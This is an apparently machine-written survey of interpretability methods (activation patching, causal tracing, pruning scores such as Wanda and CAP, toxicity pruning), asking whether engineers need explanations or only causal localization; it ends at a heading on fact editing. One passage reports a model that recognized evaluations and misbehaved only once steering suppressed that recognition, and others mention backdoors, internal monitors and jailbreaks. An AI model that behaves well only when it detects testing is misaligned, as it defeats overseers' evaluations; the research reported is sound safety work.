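# Whether practical uses of interpretability need human understanding or only causal localization

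## Locating a cause and understanding a mechanism

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers, transforms them arithmetically layer by layer, and produces an output, such as a probability for every word that could come next. Training sets the weights, which are the adjustable numbers used in this arithmetic. A large language model has billions of them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

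Engineers use some interpretability tools to prune a network (make it smaller by removing parts), to change a fact that a model repeats, and to make a model lose dangerous knowledge (unlearning). They also use such tools to monitor models while they run and to remove backdoors, which are behaviors that someone planted in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. These tasks all require some knowledge of the network's internals, but researchers disagree about how much. An engineer may need an explanation of the mechanism that a person can follow, or it may be enough to know reliably which parts cause the behavior, without knowing what those parts compute.

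### Components and the tools for testing them

A component is any part of a network that someone can single out and change. It may be a weight, a neuron (a unit that outputs one number), an attention head (a unit that moves information between word positions), a layer, or a direction in activation space. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. If a layer produces 4,000 activations, each input corresponds to a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons. Researchers often prefer directions to single neurons because the same neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads.

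Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as its average over a dataset, to see what changes. It is imprecise because it can damage several kinds of information at once. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", for example, its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it is about a certain landmark and that it states a location, and ablation can damage any of these.

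Activation patching is more selective, because its results always concern the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one, and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the other prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and measures how much the output changes. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark. Patching between one of these prompts and its Italian translation picks out components that track the language, and may miss the factual recall entirely.

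The direction of copying also matters. Copying from the original run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying the other way tests whether the behavior depends on it. If the output requires both A and B, restoring A alone won't bring the behavior back, even though A is essential. If either one is enough, corrupting A alone won't break the behavior. The second case occurs in real language models, where backup heads partly compensate when an experimenter ablates certain attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost contribution. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is unimportant.

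Causal localization means finding, by intervention, which components change a given behavior, without saying what they compute. Output tracing is a version that scores components only by their effect on the final output. One experiment is rarely enough to localize a behavior. A recent text on deep-learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls for a pattern of results in which patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. It also calls for controls that patch unrelated states. A common control of this kind, the random-component control, applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same size, because damage to almost any part of a network may change its output somewhat.

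Three other tools are common in practical work. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, for example to predict whether the sentence the model is reading is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore use probes only to suggest hypotheses that interventions would then have to confirm, though they allow that a correlation alone may be acceptable if it holds on the inputs that matter.

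A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a very large set. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at texts that activate it. Some information is lost in the process. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The labels can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction in the model's activations depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

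Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one from them. An engineer can obtain a direction with very little compute, for instance by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, and can use it without a theory of why it works.

### A score for location

Researchers have used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to investigate where a language model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the intact prompt. When the experimenters add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noised prompt again, but copy in the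 activations that chosen layers produced on the intact prompt. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, those activations carried information about the answer.

To compare one fact with another, Hase and colleagues express the recovery as a fraction of the loss:

fractional tracing effect = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Suppose that copying in the activations at one place raises the probability to 0.500, a figure invented for this example. The effect is then (0.500 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54, where 0.001 and 0.923 are measured probabilities. An effect of 0 would mean that the copied activations made no difference, and 1 would mean that they fully restored the original probability.

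A score such as 0.54 is a little less precise than it looks. It depends on how much noise the experimenter adds, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise a model may still complete the prompt correctly. It also depends on how many adjacent layers the experimenter restores together, which was ten in the published picture of the Space Needle prompt and five in most of the paper's analysis. Each layer's score is the maximum over all the word positions in the prompt. The same score is also compatible with very different explanations of what the restored layers do. They might store the association between the tower and the city, recognize the tower's name and pass it on, or carry an answer that earlier layers had already computed. Hase and colleagues found that a high score is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

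### Four levels of knowledge

It helps to separate four things that an engineer might know about a model.

Knowledge of behavior covers only the outputs the model gives for inputs someone has tried. An engineer with only this knowledge knows that GPT-J completes the prompt with "Seattle" and can retrain it on new examples without looking inside. Knowledge of location adds which components change the completion when someone intervenes on them. Knowledge of functional role adds what a component does within the computation, such as looking up the city rather than formatting the answer. A human-readable explanation is an account of the mechanism that a person can follow and use to predict new cases. For example, if the explanation is that the model matches landmarks on their first word, a person could predict that it would also place a fictional "Space Noodle" in Seattle.

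A toy network shows why locating a component does not establish its role. The network has two components in series. Component A reads the landmark in the prompt and passes a signal to component B, which prints a city. In the early-lookup version, A uses a table of landmarks and their cities to send a code for the city, and B only turns that code into a word. In the late-lookup version, A sends the identity of the landmark, and B uses a table that maps each landmark directly to the name of a city. The original prompt is about the Space Needle, and the corrupted prompt is about the Colosseum.

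| Run | Probability of "Seattle", early lookup | Probability of "Seattle", late lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, A restored | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, B restored | 1 | 1 |
| Original prompt, A corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Original prompt, B corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Both components have a fractional tracing effect of exactly 1 in both networks, and copying in the other direction does not distinguish the networks either. Suppose an engineer edits B until the Space Needle prompt yields "Portland". In the early-lookup network, B has one entry per city, so the edit renames Seattle itself, and the model also places Pike Place Market in Portland. In the late-lookup network, B has one entry per landmark, so the model still places the market in Seattle. The edit does different damage in the two networks even though their localization scores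 are the same. An engineer who knew B's role would have predicted this. Without that knowledge, the engineer could still have found the damage afterwards, but only if the test questions included the market or something else in Seattle.

Learning a component's role can take little work. In the toy example, it takes one look at A's output, which is identical for two Seattle landmarks if the lookup comes early and different if it comes late. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related ambiguity in real models. A component may affect the output only through a second component, or it may affect the output directly while the second component boosts or dampens the signal. Patching whole components does not distinguish these arrangements, but path patching does, because it changes only what one component sends to one other component. Careful causal work therefore starts to reveal components' roles before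 anyone has written an explanation.

Testing an explanation takes an extra step, because the experimenter has to derive a prediction from it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two inputs, holds the third separately, and then combines them. On the inputs 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum would be 4 and the output 9; on 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum would be 9 and the output 15. If an experimenter copies the internal state that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from the second run into the first, the hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 5 = 14, which neither run produced. The explanation gains real support if the network outputs 14 and its outputs also match the predictions for swaps on many other inputs.

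### The case that location is enough

Pruning, editing and removing a backdoor are all interventions, and an engineer can measure whether they worked. After pruning, the engineer can check whether the smaller network keeps its accuracy. After an edit, they can check whether the model gives the new answer when the question is worded in several ways, and whether the edit leaves neighboring facts unchanged. Explaining the mechanism behind an edit doesn't change its results on these tests. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

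The best-known statement of this outlook in current interpretability research comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had earlier pursued something close to complete reverse engineering. The team's leader described the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), and the team explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wants to judge interpretability work by measured success on concrete tasks and to try the simplest methods first.

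The main example involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The model unexpectedly scored 0 percent on Anthropic's existing tests for misbehavior because it had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering direction associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The method worked even though the researchers understood very little of what was going on inside the model.

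The example falls slightly short of showing that locating a cause is enough. The researchers worked without an account of the mechanism, but they started from a human concept, because somebody had to suspect that the model was recognizing tests and write a pair of prompts that captured the idea. The DeepMind team also concedes that it is hard to verify that a change in behavior comes from suppressed recognition rather than from a side effect of the steering.

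Maya Krishnan made an earlier, philosophical version of the argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan objects that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want it for some other end, such as justification or non-discrimination. If those ends can be reached in other ways, people who insist on interpretability are mistaking one possible solution for the problem. Krishnan also separates causes from reasons. The path by which an input triggers activity in a network does not straightforwardly justify the output, any more than a report on someone's neurons would justify an answer they gave. This is a problem for both camps, since a complete causal explanation would not justify a decision any better than a location score does. Krishnan does not claim to have shown that the concept should be dropped. Pedeferri (2021), in a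 summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, accepts most of the analysis but still wants explanations, partly to protect people's right to know how a system reached a decision about them.

Sharkey and colleagues aim to understand how models work, but they write that some goals need little or no progress in describing what components do. One of their examples is a monitor that raises an alarm when a model produces an output by an unusual internal route. Such a monitor has to distinguish between routes but may not need a description of them.

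### The case for understanding more

The first difficulty is that a measurement covers only the inputs that someone tested. Heimersheim and Nanda state that results from their own method, patching, hold only for the chosen distribution of prompts. Even within that distribution, an average can be misleading. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers hold responsible for a task, matched the full model well on average but poorly on individual examples.

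Before any measurement begins, someone also has to decide what counts as a fault. Causal localization can establish that a classifier relies on some feature of its inputs, but whether it should do so depends on the task. Sharkey and colleagues expect that people may have to judge which features are supposed to matter. To make that judgment, a person must know at least roughly what a component responds to, which is somewhat more than its location but much less than a full explanation.

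Defenders of explanation give most weight to its value for prediction. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes this argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 defense of the goal that the DeepMind team had given up. Gao compares a fix that works for unknown reasons to toggling software settings until a program runs again. Nobody can tell when such a fix will fail. Someone who knows why it works has a better idea of which changes would break it, and that matters most if future systems differ a lot from present ones. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks, had held a similar view for years. According to Evan Hubinger's 2019 account, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah hoped that better tools would catch problems in advance and let engineers design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error. The Alignment Research Center,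 a nonprofit, also pursues this approach. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misaligned behavior.

Gao cites the shrinking size of explanations as evidence of progress. A well-known circuit from 2022, for a simple grammatical task in a small language model, contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's group can now explain behavior of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it trained from scratch to have sparse connections. Gao also admits that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest available tests of an explanation. The essay gives no case in which someone used an explanation to predict a failure that ordinary testing had missed. The claim about prediction is plausible but so far has little direct evidence.

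One reply to Gao's essay denies that the goal makes sense. The commenter argues that a large model absorbs more detail from the world than any person can hold. A person can't look up only the relevant part either, because some structure elsewhere in the network might always invalidate the answer. If defenders of explanation then settle for arguments that are good enough, the commenter says, their work is pragmatic too. The commenter still expects many of the ambitious projects to carry over better to future systems, and wants them to continue.

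### Several explanations for one network

The predictive argument assumes there is an explanation to find. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either. The two procedures agree on every input but use different intermediate steps, so they are different explanations, and ideally causal tests could decide between them.

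In 2025 researchers tested this hope on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They used both of the usual methods. One finds a part of the network that reproduces the behavior and then interprets it. The other starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for states that match its steps, under interventions like those on the three-number adder. Neither method gave a unique answer. Many different circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match more than one set of internal states.

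These networks were tiny, and fewer algorithms might fit a large model trained on varied data. But a large model also has far more internal states that a candidate algorithm could match, so size alone gives little reason to expect fewer fits. Much depends on how strict the matching rules are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that lax rules may admit too many claims about what a system represents.

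A pragmatic reply is that uniqueness may not matter for use. If two explanations both predict the model's behavior and both lead to interventions that work, an engineer can use either. This seems right, but it gives up much of the reason for wanting an explanation, which was to cover inputs that haven't been tested. Two explanations that match on every test so far may predict different behavior on the next input. And if the engineer is relying on the record of successful predictions, a readable account of the mechanism deserves no more trust than any other predictor with the same record.

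### How far a causal claim reaches

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, address the dispute by considering which claims different kinds of evidence can support. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association, the next is the effect of an intervention, and the highest is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

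Joshi and colleagues use refusal, when a model declines a harmful request, as their worked example. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim a causal effect for the conditions tested. This does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). A counterfactual claim, on the top rung, says that a certain change would have produced a refusal on one specific prompt that got through. The claim covers only that prompt, and extending it to others requires a model of the underlying structure. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable at present.

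In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half of the claims could be read as asserting more than the method had established. In a typical case, a paper reports a patching result as "the circuit" for a behavior. The estimate of half depends heavily on how the study assigned verbs such as "encodes" to rungs of the ladder. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

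Joshi and colleagues argue, against the purely pragmatic view, that success on a test task is informative only if the test rules out internal explanations that would pass it and then fail in use. Their example is probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on familiar data but failed when the data changed. This is a serious objection to relying on test scores alone, but meeting it requires tighter causal evidence, which need not take a form that a person can follow. Joshi and colleagues themselves expect that the right causal variables may include some that people have no words for.

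Joshi and colleagues also suggest that different tasks require different amounts of certainty about a model's internal variables. A binary classifier can tolerate considerable mixing among the variables, as long as a flat boundary still separates the two groups. Steering requires the right subspace for a concept, but the variables within it can remain entangled. Editing a single piece of knowledge is the most demanding, because the engineer has to isolate it from everything stored beside it. They offer this ranking as a subject for research, and one question they leave open is what the weakest sufficient condition is for reliable steering or editing.

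## Pruning a network to make it smaller

Engineers prune a network to save memory and make it run faster. They want the smaller network to behave like the original and don't mind which components remain, so pruning requires little knowledge of the network's internals. The most successful methods use causal localization at most, and retraining the network afterwards often matters more than how the engineers chose what to remove.

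### The procedure

The engineer first chooses what kind of unit to remove. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. A compromise, 2:4 sparsity, allows at most two nonzero weights in each group of four adjacent weights. Removing scattered weights usually harms the network least, but ordinary graphics processors gain little speed from it. Some can run faster with the 2:4 pattern. The choice depends on the hardware and the network's general design, not on what the particular model has learned.

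The engineer then scores each unit's importance, in most methods by running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. Scoring is the only step that uses knowledge of location. After that, the engineer only has to sort the units by score and remove the lowest until the network reaches a budget, such as 50 percent sparsity, where half the weights are zero.

Testing the pruned network requires knowledge of its behavior, usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If the result is poor, the engineer retrains the remaining weights on ordinary text, which again needs only examples of behavior. No step requires knowing a component's functional role, let alone having a human-readable explanation of it.

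### Two ways to score a weight

Magnitude pruning, the oldest common method, removes the weights closest to zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule called Wanda that also considers how large a weight's input tends to be:

magnitude score = |weight|

Wanda score = |weight| × norm of the input

An input's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the calibration text. Suppose a neuron has two inputs. The first has a weight of 0.9 and an input norm of 0.5, and the second has a weight of 0.3 and an input norm of 4. Magnitude pruning drops the second weight, because 0.3 is less than 0.9. The Wanda scores are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so Wanda drops the first weight.

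Wanda makes the better choice for this neuron. Setting a weight to zero removes the product of weight and input from the neuron's output, so the Wanda score equals the size of the resulting change on the calibration text. But a change in one neuron's output may have little effect on the model's final answer. Both weights in the example must feed the same neuron, because Wanda ranks a weight only against others that do. Input size matters a great deal in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than typical ones.

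SparseGPT, a slightly earlier method, also adjusts the surviving weights so that each layer's outputs on the calibration text change as little as possible. Its score accounts for correlations between inputs, and if these are ignored, it reduces to the square of Wanda's score. Sun and colleagues compared the methods at 50 percent sparsity on seven tasks. LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0 percent before pruning, 46.9 after magnitude pruning, 54.9 after SparseGPT and 54.2 after Wanda. On the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2, SparseGPT and Wanda both roughly matched the original model. *ROSE* (2026) reviews later methods, including one that revises Wanda's choice of weights and another that adds a compact correction to each pruned weight matrix.

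### Retraining narrows the differences

All these results come from networks that were not retrained after pruning. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each method the same amount of retraining and compared it with their own, BEST. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, which scores 5.47 before pruning.

| Method | 70% removed, no retraining | 70%, retrained | 90%, retrained | 99%, retrained |
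|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | about 44,000 | 7.72 | 13.18 | 50.40 |
| Wanda | 69.91 | 8.06 | 15.61 | 44.52 |
| SparseGPT | 26.02 | 7.74 | 13.41 | 35.53 |
| BEST | – | 7.52 | 11.60 | 19.67 |

Magnitude pruning ruins the model at 70 percent sparsity unless the model is retrained. With retraining, magnitude pruning does as well as SparseGPT and slightly better than Wanda. The score used to choose which weights to remove then matters only when very few weights are left.

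BEST prunes gradually while training continues. It scores each weight as half the squared weight times a running average of the squared gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the training loss responds to a small change in the weight. The training software already keeps this average, so computing the score takes almost no extra work. When Jang and colleagues used the same score to remove 90 percent of the weights at once and then retrained, perplexity rose from 11.60 to 14.11, a worse result than magnitude pruning with retraining. At 90 percent, the gradual schedule seems to have helped more than the better score.

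BEST also outperforms ELSA, the previous leading method at extreme sparsity. With equal training data and 95 percent of the weights removed, perplexity was 24.34 for BEST and 38.91 for ELSA. The full BEST recipe took about ten hours on four data-center processors, while SparseGPT takes 15 minutes on one. Pruning still worsens performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The pruned models only narrowly outperform unpruned models of comparable size, so an engineer who wants a small model should also consider using an unpruned one.

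### Measuring what each attention head contributes

Sheth, Lin and colleagues used causal localization more directly in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the model's loss rose on 128 problems from each of three reasoning sets: GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). To limit the influence of odd examples, they split the problems into three groups and took the median effect.

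They then converted each head's effect into a factor between 1 and 10 and multiplied the size of every weight in the head by that factor. For example, a weight of 0.3 in a head with factor 8 scores 2.4 and outranks a weight of 0.9 in a head with factor 1. They removed the lowest-scoring weights in the whole network first. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, have no heads, so their weights got the average factor of the attention heads in the same layer.

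Sheth and colleagues tested this method, causal attribution pruning (CAP), on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct without retraining. Wanda was the only competing method.

| Model | Weights removed | Method | GSM8K (%) | StrategyQA (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0% | Original | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.23 |
| | 10% | Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 8.37 |
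| | 10% | CAP | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.44 |
| | 20% | Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 8.70 |
| | 20% | CAP | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 9.57 |
| | 50% | Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 55.6 |
| | 50% | CAP | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 428.2 |
| Mistral | 0% | Original | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 6.20 |
| | 10% | Wanda | 46.4 | 65.1 | 34.0 | 5.83 |
| | 10% | CAP | 45.7 | 65.3 | 34.2 | 5.85 |
| | 20% | Wanda | 43.6 | 63.8 | 34.9 | 5.89 |
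| | 20% | CAP | 44.4 | 64.8 | 33.4 | 5.93 |
| | 50% | Wanda | 11.5 | 49.5 | 44.7 | 9.82 |
| | 50% | CAP | 27.3 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 10.5 |

CAP is ahead in nine of the twelve accuracy comparisons at 10 and 20 percent sparsity, but in five of those nine the margin is a point or less. The most notable result is on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3 at 20 percent sparsity, where CAP scores 70.8 and Wanda 43.9. At 50 percent, CAP severely damages Llama-3, which Sheth and colleagues attribute to the rough scores for the feed-forward layers.

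Some of these scores are doubtful measures of reasoning. Llama-3 pruned with Wanda scores higher on GSM8K with 20 percent of its weights removed than with 10 percent. With both methods, Mistral's science score rises when pruning increases from 20 to 50 percent. CAP's 6.9 percent on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, so the pruned model must often have failed to answer in the required format. The evaluation reads only the final line of each response, so damage to formatting may explain part of the other gaps too. Wanda at 20 percent sparsity also doesn't always harm reasoning. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a language model judge rated the reasoning of a model pruned this way slightly above the original's on competition mathematics, by 2.63 to 2.50.

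Besides using causal scores, CAP ranks weights across the whole network, while Wanda ranks them neuron by neuron, so the causal scores may not have produced the gains. Shuffling the scores among the heads would have tested this.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, had already tried a different way to trace importance back from the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a relevance score for the output and divides it among the components that contributed, layer by layer. If two inputs contribute 0.45 and 1.2 to a neuron with relevance 1, they receive 0.27 and 0.73. Unlike Wanda, LRP accounts for whether the neuron is relevant to the output. If it isn't, both inputs receive nothing, however large their contributions.

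LRP traces effects to the final output, but this didn't help with general compression. At 50 percent sparsity, Wanda beat LRP on accuracy in all three models tested, by 0.75 to 1.9 points, and on perplexity in two. LRP was better at finding the small set of weights behind one specific task, and it overtook Wanda when it had more calibration text. The tracing seems to help most when the engineer cares about a particular output.

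### The wrong target gives the wrong location

Scoring only the final answer is a poor way to measure a head's effect on a task when the model writes out its reasoning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tested four Qwen-based models on GSM8K. By the time these models reach the final answer, their written reasoning has usually stated it. They can copy it almost regardless of which head is missing, so the scores carry almost no information about each head's effect.

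In the two models with 1.5 billion weights, pruning heads by their effect on the answer gave accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than pruning them by their effect on the reasoning text. The results for the two 7-billion-weight models were too noisy to show which method was better. Mishra checked that Sheth and colleagues had not made the mistake of scoring heads by their effect on the answer.

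Mishra also tried to localize reasoning more finely. The effects of single neurons were too small to measure reliably, and rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. The effects weren't additive either. In 90 percent of groups of 100, removing the whole group changed the loss in the opposite direction from the sum of the individual effects.

In another experiment, Mishra came closer to testing functional role by looking for neurons that mattered specifically for reasoning. The measure was a neuron's importance on reasoning text minus its importance on matched text without reasoning. Removing the top 1 percent of neurons on this measure raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1 percent by plain importance. Subtracting importance scores is only a crude way to identify a role, but in this test it was a worse guide than plain importance to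 which neurons an engineer should protect.

### Losses that the usual tests miss

A pruned model can seem undamaged if nobody tests the ability it lost. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60 percent sparsity with SparseGPT and varied only the calibration text. They used C4 (a standard collection of web pages), MetaMath (a set of math problems), or an equal mixture of general text, commonsense questions, code and math. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that each pruned version kept.

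| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Equal mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

When the calibration text was only web pages, the pruned model lost nearly all its ability to write code. Average accuracy on the commonsense tests that researchers often use to judge pruning varied by only 2.85 points across four calibration sets. The mixture's advantage over C4, averaged over the four abilities, grew from 4.6 points at 30 percent sparsity to 18.8 at 60 percent, and it persisted on tests not used to build the mixture. The advantage was much smaller with Wanda than with SparseGPT, perhaps because SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest.

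Perplexity can be misleading in the same way. Pruning one of Mishra's larger models with answer-based scores left it about 20 points less accurate than pruning it with reasoning-based scores, but slightly better at predicting the reasoning text. The accuracy gap may be due to chance, since there were only three repetitions, but accuracy and perplexity don't have to agree.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose listing the abilities worth keeping, with examples of each. This list relies on knowledge of the model's behavior, and someone has to remember to include code. In principle, an explanation of the model could do better by showing that certain weights support a rare skill before anyone prunes them.

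Mishra made one attempt to predict a loss in advance, registering the prediction that pruning by answer-based importance scores would do the most harm in models where almost all of that importance fell on a single head. The results leaned the other way, with a rank correlation of −0.80, but this is weak evidence because there were only four models, two of them noisy.

Image classifiers provide better evidence that knowledge of a network's internals could forecast damage from pruning. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied vision transformers. For each of 100 image classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang found a circuit, a small set of activations that reproduces the model's decisions about the class when all other activations are held at their averages. Classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy after 90 percent pruning and retraining,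 with rank correlations of about 0.4.

In a separate test without retraining, Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights with Wanda, then put back only those inside a class's own circuit. This undid 93 percent of the damage, measured as the drop in the probability the model gave to the right class, summed over classes. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random components undid at most 42 percent. Accuracy on alligators fell from 92 to 48 percent after pruning and returned to 92 after the weights in the alligator circuit were restored.

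An engineer could extract these circuits before pruning and use them to decide which classes to check. But the circuits only give locations, and Zhang did not need to work out what any part of them computed. No one in these studies predicted a lost ability from knowing a component's role, perhaps partly because researchers have rarely tried.

### A smaller network is not a simpler one

Zhang also tested whether pruning makes a model easier to understand by leaving only the essential parts of a computation. Pruning and retraining slightly increased the number of parts a person would have to interpret. Among circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well, the average circuit contained 15.0 percent of the activations in the original model and between 15.6 and 15.9 percent after pruning and retraining. The pruned circuits had three to nine times fewer weights, but only because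 pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

The language models that Leo Gao's group trained to be sparse from the start do have much smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that such training can organize the computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organized. Nobody has yet tested this by training a vision transformer to be sparse from the start and comparing it with the same architecture pruned after training.

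Pruning doesn't seem to make a network much harder to interpret. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B using the pruning method Wanda. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models worked almost as well on the pruned models as autoencoders trained on the pruned models themselves.

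### Pruning to remove a behavior

Pruning can also reduce an unwanted behavior if the engineer removes the parts that matter for it. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, used it to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. They treated the model as a graph of 158 nodes, mainly attention heads and feed-forward layers, with 11,611 connections between them. They gave each connection an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, then used training to lower the strengths so that the model became worse at predicting toxic forum posts, with penalties for doing worse on ordinary text and for cutting many connections. Finally, they rounded every strength to 0 or 1.

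This procedure cut 12 connections. On prompts that had drawn highly toxic responses from the original model, the average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. A second version replaced the signals on 84 connections with their averages and lowered the score to 0.441.

Fine-tuning on the same two goals reduced toxic output more than the 12 cuts did, almost eliminating it, with a score of 0.008. But it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. Its loss on that text rose from 4.617 to 7.402, while the pruned model's loss rose only to 4.623.

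Li and colleagues didn't work out what the 12 connections carried, and they didn't need to for this result. People chose the examples that defined what counts as toxic, and training found which connections to cut. Interpreting those connections might have shown whether cutting them suppressed hostility or mostly swearing, which a toxicity score can fail to distinguish. A test on politely worded abuse could also have shown this, if someone had thought to run it.

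Later work has kept this division of labor. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues compared LRP scores on 93 prompts that produced toxic responses with scores on general text, and removed 100 neurons that mattered for the toxic responses but little for the general text. This reduced toxicity in a small language model without raising perplexity. *SafeSeek* learns on-or-off masks to find the components behind safety-related behavior, including backdoors, which engineers also try to disable by pruning neurons. These methods use example texts to define the behavior, so the pruning can be no more precise than the examples. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues warn that their method depends on examples that isolate the unwanted behavior from abilities the model should keep.

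## Changing a stored fact

Facts that a language model learned in training go out of date, and retraining the model to correct a few answers is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact, such as who runs a company, by altering a small part of the weights. Unlike most pruning methods, the best-known editing methods are based on a theory of where a model stores facts and how it retrieves them, so they are a good test of whether such a theory helps.

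### Finding a layer and rewriting it

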